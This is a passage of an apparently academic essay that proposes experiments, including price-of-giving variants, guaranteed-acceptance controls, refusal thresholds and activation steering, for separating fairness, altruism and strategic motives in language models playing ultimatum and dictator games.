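This is 0.60 if she gives nothing, 0.70 if she gives half and 0.75 if she gives three quarters. If she gives more than that, she ends up with less than the recipient and the value drops. The selfish strategist gives nothing, and the rule follower gives half the tokens, which leaves him with three times as much as the recipient.

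The proposer has to give up a lot to reach equality in this test, and she will do so only if the weight on her dislike of being ahead is above 0.75. With a weight of 0.6 she would give half in the ordinary game and nothing in this one, so a gift of zero doesn't prove that she doesn't care about equality. Reversing the values, so that a token is worth 1 to the giver and 3 to the recipient, lowers the required weight to 0.25 and the equalising gift to 25%. Running both versions covers both weak and strong preferences.

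The two versions also help identify altruists. By the square-root formula used earlier, an altruist who weighs both players equally gives 25% when giving is expensive and 75% when it is cheap, while an equality-seeker does the reverse.

Dodivers and Rafai have already varied the price of giving for two ChatGPT models, and Zhang and colleagues did so for Llama-3.1-8B by multiplying its gifts by factors from 0.1 to 10. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a newer set of fifteen tests, which includes eight choices with eleven options each that vary the price. None of the tests is an ultimatum game, so they can measure what a model prefers when nobody can refuse, but not how it responds to the threat of refusal.

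### Removing the threat but keeping the words

An ultimatum game with a responder who accepts any offer removes the threat of rejection but keeps the vocabulary of the ultimatum prompt. Researchers could adapt Zhang and colleagues' version by keeping the sentence that says both players receive 0 after a rejection and adding that the other player has already agreed to accept any proposal.

Write A for the mean offer in this control. The offer gap then has two parts:

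U − D = (U − A) + (A − D)

The first part is the effect of the threat with the wording almost unchanged, and the second is the effect of the wording with no threat in either game. In the ten-model comparison, for example, Kimi K1.5 offered about 5% in the ultimatum game and 35% in the dictator game. If it also offered 5% to a responder who accepts anything, the whole negative gap would come from the wording, including the advice in the prompt. If it offered 35%, the threat itself would be lowering its offers.

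Cook and colleagues' dictator game is close to this control, but its recipient can still refuse, and some models wrongly treated refusal as a risk. Guaranteeing acceptance makes that mistake less likely.

The guarantee could also make the responder seem needy or unusually easy-going, and a model might give more or less for that reason. Cook and colleagues describe a proposal by Gui and Toubia (2023) to tell the model what the experimenters are varying, so that it has less to infer. But a model told the purpose of an experiment may produce the result the experimenters appear to expect. Experimenters could compare offers under two reasons for the guarantee, such as the responder's own choice and a form with no box for refusal, to see whether the reason matters.

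### Making refusal cheaper

In Suleiman's version of the ultimatum game, a refusal shrinks both shares instead of reducing them to zero. This version can tell all three proposers apart in a single game if the responder also insists on more than half.

In one test, the responder refuses any offer below 55%, and a refusal reduces each player's proposed share by 40% (delta = 0.6). The selfish strategist offers nothing, because this leaves 0.60 after the refusal, while offering 55% leaves only 0.45. The inequity-averse proposer offers 55%, because an accepted offer of 55% is worth 0.45 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.37, while a refused even split is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The rule follower offers 50%.

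However, this design needs a more complicated prompt. A model that fails may have lost track of the rules, so researchers would need to ask it, in a separate session, what each player receives after a refused offer of 50%. GPT-3.5 failed simpler questions. Graded penalties, with or without a threshold, don't seem to have been tried on language models.

A related check removes the other player. The model chooses x and receives 1 − x with probability x / 0.4, capped at certainty. A selfish strategist faces the same odds in the ordinary ultimatum game, so the best choice is again 0.4. In *Sparks of Rationality*, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value when its reasoning was switched on. If a model picks 0.4 in the gamble but offers half in the ultimatum game, poor arithmetic isn't the reason for its even split.

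### Games that don't look like the published ones

Teo proposes testing whether models' choices stay the same when a game is paraphrased, to check whether they are recalling the solutions of famous games. Changing the rules is a stronger test. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) added one turn to the ultimatum game, so that the second player makes the final offer and the first player decides whether to accept it. GPT-4 played the two-turn game much as theory recommends but didn't fully carry that strategy over to the three-turn game, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. Good play in the standard game may therefore be partly due to familiarity, which is a reason to test thresholds and prices that the published games don't use.

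A new story can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that placed the same four games in settings such as a meeting of chief executives or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5's choices varied a lot with the setting. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, but in the prisoner's dilemma it always cooperated in the chat between friends and never in the other settings.

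People react to wording too. According to *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), they cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game", and their giving in six dictator games depended on how the options were labeled. So a model whose offers shift when the story changes may be responding as people do. To tell whether the shift is unusual, we would have to compare the model's offers with those of people who read the same story.

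A good story would give both parties an equal claim to the money and a natural reason for both to lose it. The currency trade that Cook and colleagues used did not give them an equal claim. For example, two coworkers win a prize, one drafts the division, and the prize lapses unless both sign. In the dictator version, only the drafter has to sign. In the threshold version, the other coworker has left signed instructions not to accept less than 60%. Comparing these versions with each other, not with the standard games, keeps the story's own effect from being counted in the gap.

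### Varying what the proposer believes

A strategic proposer should offer more when she expects more refusals. Araujo and Uhlig changed the responder from an AI to a person, which may have affected offers partly by changing those expectations. A test could set expectations more cleanly by telling the proposer the lowest offer the responder will accept. No published experiment appears to have given a language model a binding minimum above half the total.

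The nearest result comes from agents that learned through play. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) used a language model's answers to train artificial responders. The two agents settled on a split of $8 and $2 when the responder refused offers below 20%, and near half each when it refused unbalanced splits. One would expect this of a proposer that learns from its payoffs, but neither responder demanded more than half, and learning a threshold by trial is different from reading it in a prompt.

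For *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games between models. Their "prosocial beliefs" are assigned characters (greedy, fair or selfless), not beliefs about the other player. The responder's character had no significant effect on how far opening proposals departed from the human norm. That isn't evidence that proposers ignore the threat of refusal, because responders could not influence an opening proposal. The threat was also weak at first, since a refusal only led to another round, up to a limit of five.

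Some models had to reason about the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions (theory of mind) before proposing. Their proposals came closer to the norms for their characters than those of models told to think step by step. But models with no reasoning instructions did almost as well (improvements of 0.16 and 0.14 on the same scale), and most differences between reasoning methods disappeared in a stricter analysis. Thinking about the responder therefore had little clear effect of its own.

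Greedy proposers ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training for cooperation held them back. Resistance from responders could also have done so. The dictator game would help decide between the two explanations because recipients can't refuse an offer. If a greedy model still gives away more than a third of the money there, the threat of refusal isn't what restrains it.

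### More reasoning, or better examples?

If models offer half out of habit, more careful reasoning might move them towards a strategic offer. In *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to divide 100 coins as the proposer in an ultimatum game, with 1,000 simulated players in each condition.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-4's offers |
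|---|---|
| Instructions only | Almost all 50 |
| Ten examples of human decisions | Mostly 50, then 40 |
| The same examples, each with a reason | Mostly 40, then 45 (at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5) |

Kitadai and colleagues conclude that better reasoning brings play closer to the selfish prediction. The shift in offers from 50 to 40 fits that conclusion, but the examples in the prompt could also have caused it. The examples came from real players, the researchers wrote the reasons, and GPT-4 may have imitated both. At a temperature of zero, the most common offer under the prompt with reasons was 55, which is a move away from the selfish prediction. When GPT-4 played the responder with these examples, it accepted nearly everything above 20, so a selfish proposer facing a copy of itself could have offered far less than 40.

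The team ran no dictator game. If reasoning makes a model more strategic, it should move ultimatum offers closer to what responders will accept but leave dictator gifts unchanged, since those reflect the model's preferences. If reasoning makes the model more selfish, dictator gifts should fall too. The tests could prompt the model with worked examples from an unrelated problem, which would encourage reasoning without giving it an offer to copy.

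A follow-up, *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), gave models detailed characters based on 21 behavioural measures. The models then behaved more like human responders, but they still differed from people as proposers.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering could in principle change a model's generosity and its expectations separately. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) came closest to doing this, using the small model Qwen 2.5-7B. The steering adjustment was built from the model's altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as charity and helping colleagues. It raised the model's dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and also raised its ultimatum offers. Neither an equal-split rule nor inequity aversion would produce a gift above half, so the adjustment seems to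 increase generosity in general.

Sun and Zhang built a second adjustment from the model's expectations of other people's altruism. It had a larger effect than the first on the model's predictions of what another player would give, which suggests that the model represents its own generosity and other people's at least partly separately. They did not test the second adjustment on offers.

The informative experiment would adjust a proposer model to expect more refusals. If the proposer is strategic, its ultimatum offers should rise and its dictator gifts should stay the same. The adjustment would have to be built from expectations about refusal, because generosity and tolerance of low offers are different traits.

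Zhang and colleagues' work on Llama counts somewhat against the idea that "half" is a reflex. They sorted the internal features linked to generosity by whether each was more active during quick judgments, such as rating the mood of a sentence, or during problems with several steps, such as school mathematics. Switching the reasoning-related features from their generous to their selfish values lowered the average gift by 10.3 points, compared with 1.0 point for the quick-judgment features. The researchers caution, however, that these labels describe activity on test questions and don't establish human-like ways of thinking.

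Their evidence doesn't distinguish a concern for equality from a rule of answering "half", because they classed a feature as related to fairness if it made words such as "split", "half" or "50" more likely. The rule would presumably need such features too. Their price-of-giving prompts could help distinguish the two. When a gift is multiplied by four, giving 20% makes the payoffs equal. Steering towards generosity raised gifts at this price, but the increase alone doesn't show which explanation is right. It would suggest a concern for equality if gifts stopped rising at 20%, and the rule if they rose to 50%.

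### Reading the threshold and price results together

Researchers could first try the tests on models that they have assigned a motive. Phelps and Russell found that GPT-3.5's dictator gifts matched descriptions such as "altruistic" or "selfish" to some extent. They also describe work by Horton, in which instructions to care only about fairness, total payoff or one's own payoff had the expected effects on newer versions of GPT-3 but no effect on older ones. If a model told to care only about equal payoffs gives 50% of its tokens when they are worth three times as much to the giver, the prompt is probably too hard to follow, and the same answer from an uninstructed model would be weak evidence about its motive.

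For a model that gives half in the plain dictator game, the two decisive conditions can then be read together.

| Offer when the responder refuses less than 60% | Gift when tokens are worth 3 to the giver and 1 to the recipient | Most natural reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | The model responds to the threat and prefers equal payoffs | Whether "make the payoffs equal" is itself only a learned rule |
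| 60% | 50% | It responds to the threat but falls back on half when nobody can refuse | Whether it noticed what the tokens were worth |
| 60% | 25% | It responds to the threat and is altruistic | Whether it gives more when giving is cheap, as an altruist should |
| 60% | 0% | It responds to the threat and has at most a moderate preference for equality | Whether it gives 25% when giving is cheap |
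| 50% | 75% | It responds to payoffs but not to the threat | Whether it would rather be refused than fall behind, which a 55% threshold would help to show |
| 50% | 50% | It follows an equal-split rule | Whether it understood either game |

Testing the five conditions in the first table and the combined game with delta = 0.6, each in 20 wordings with ten replies per wording, would take only 1,200 replies per model. The ten-model comparison used up to 3,000 per model for its two standard games.
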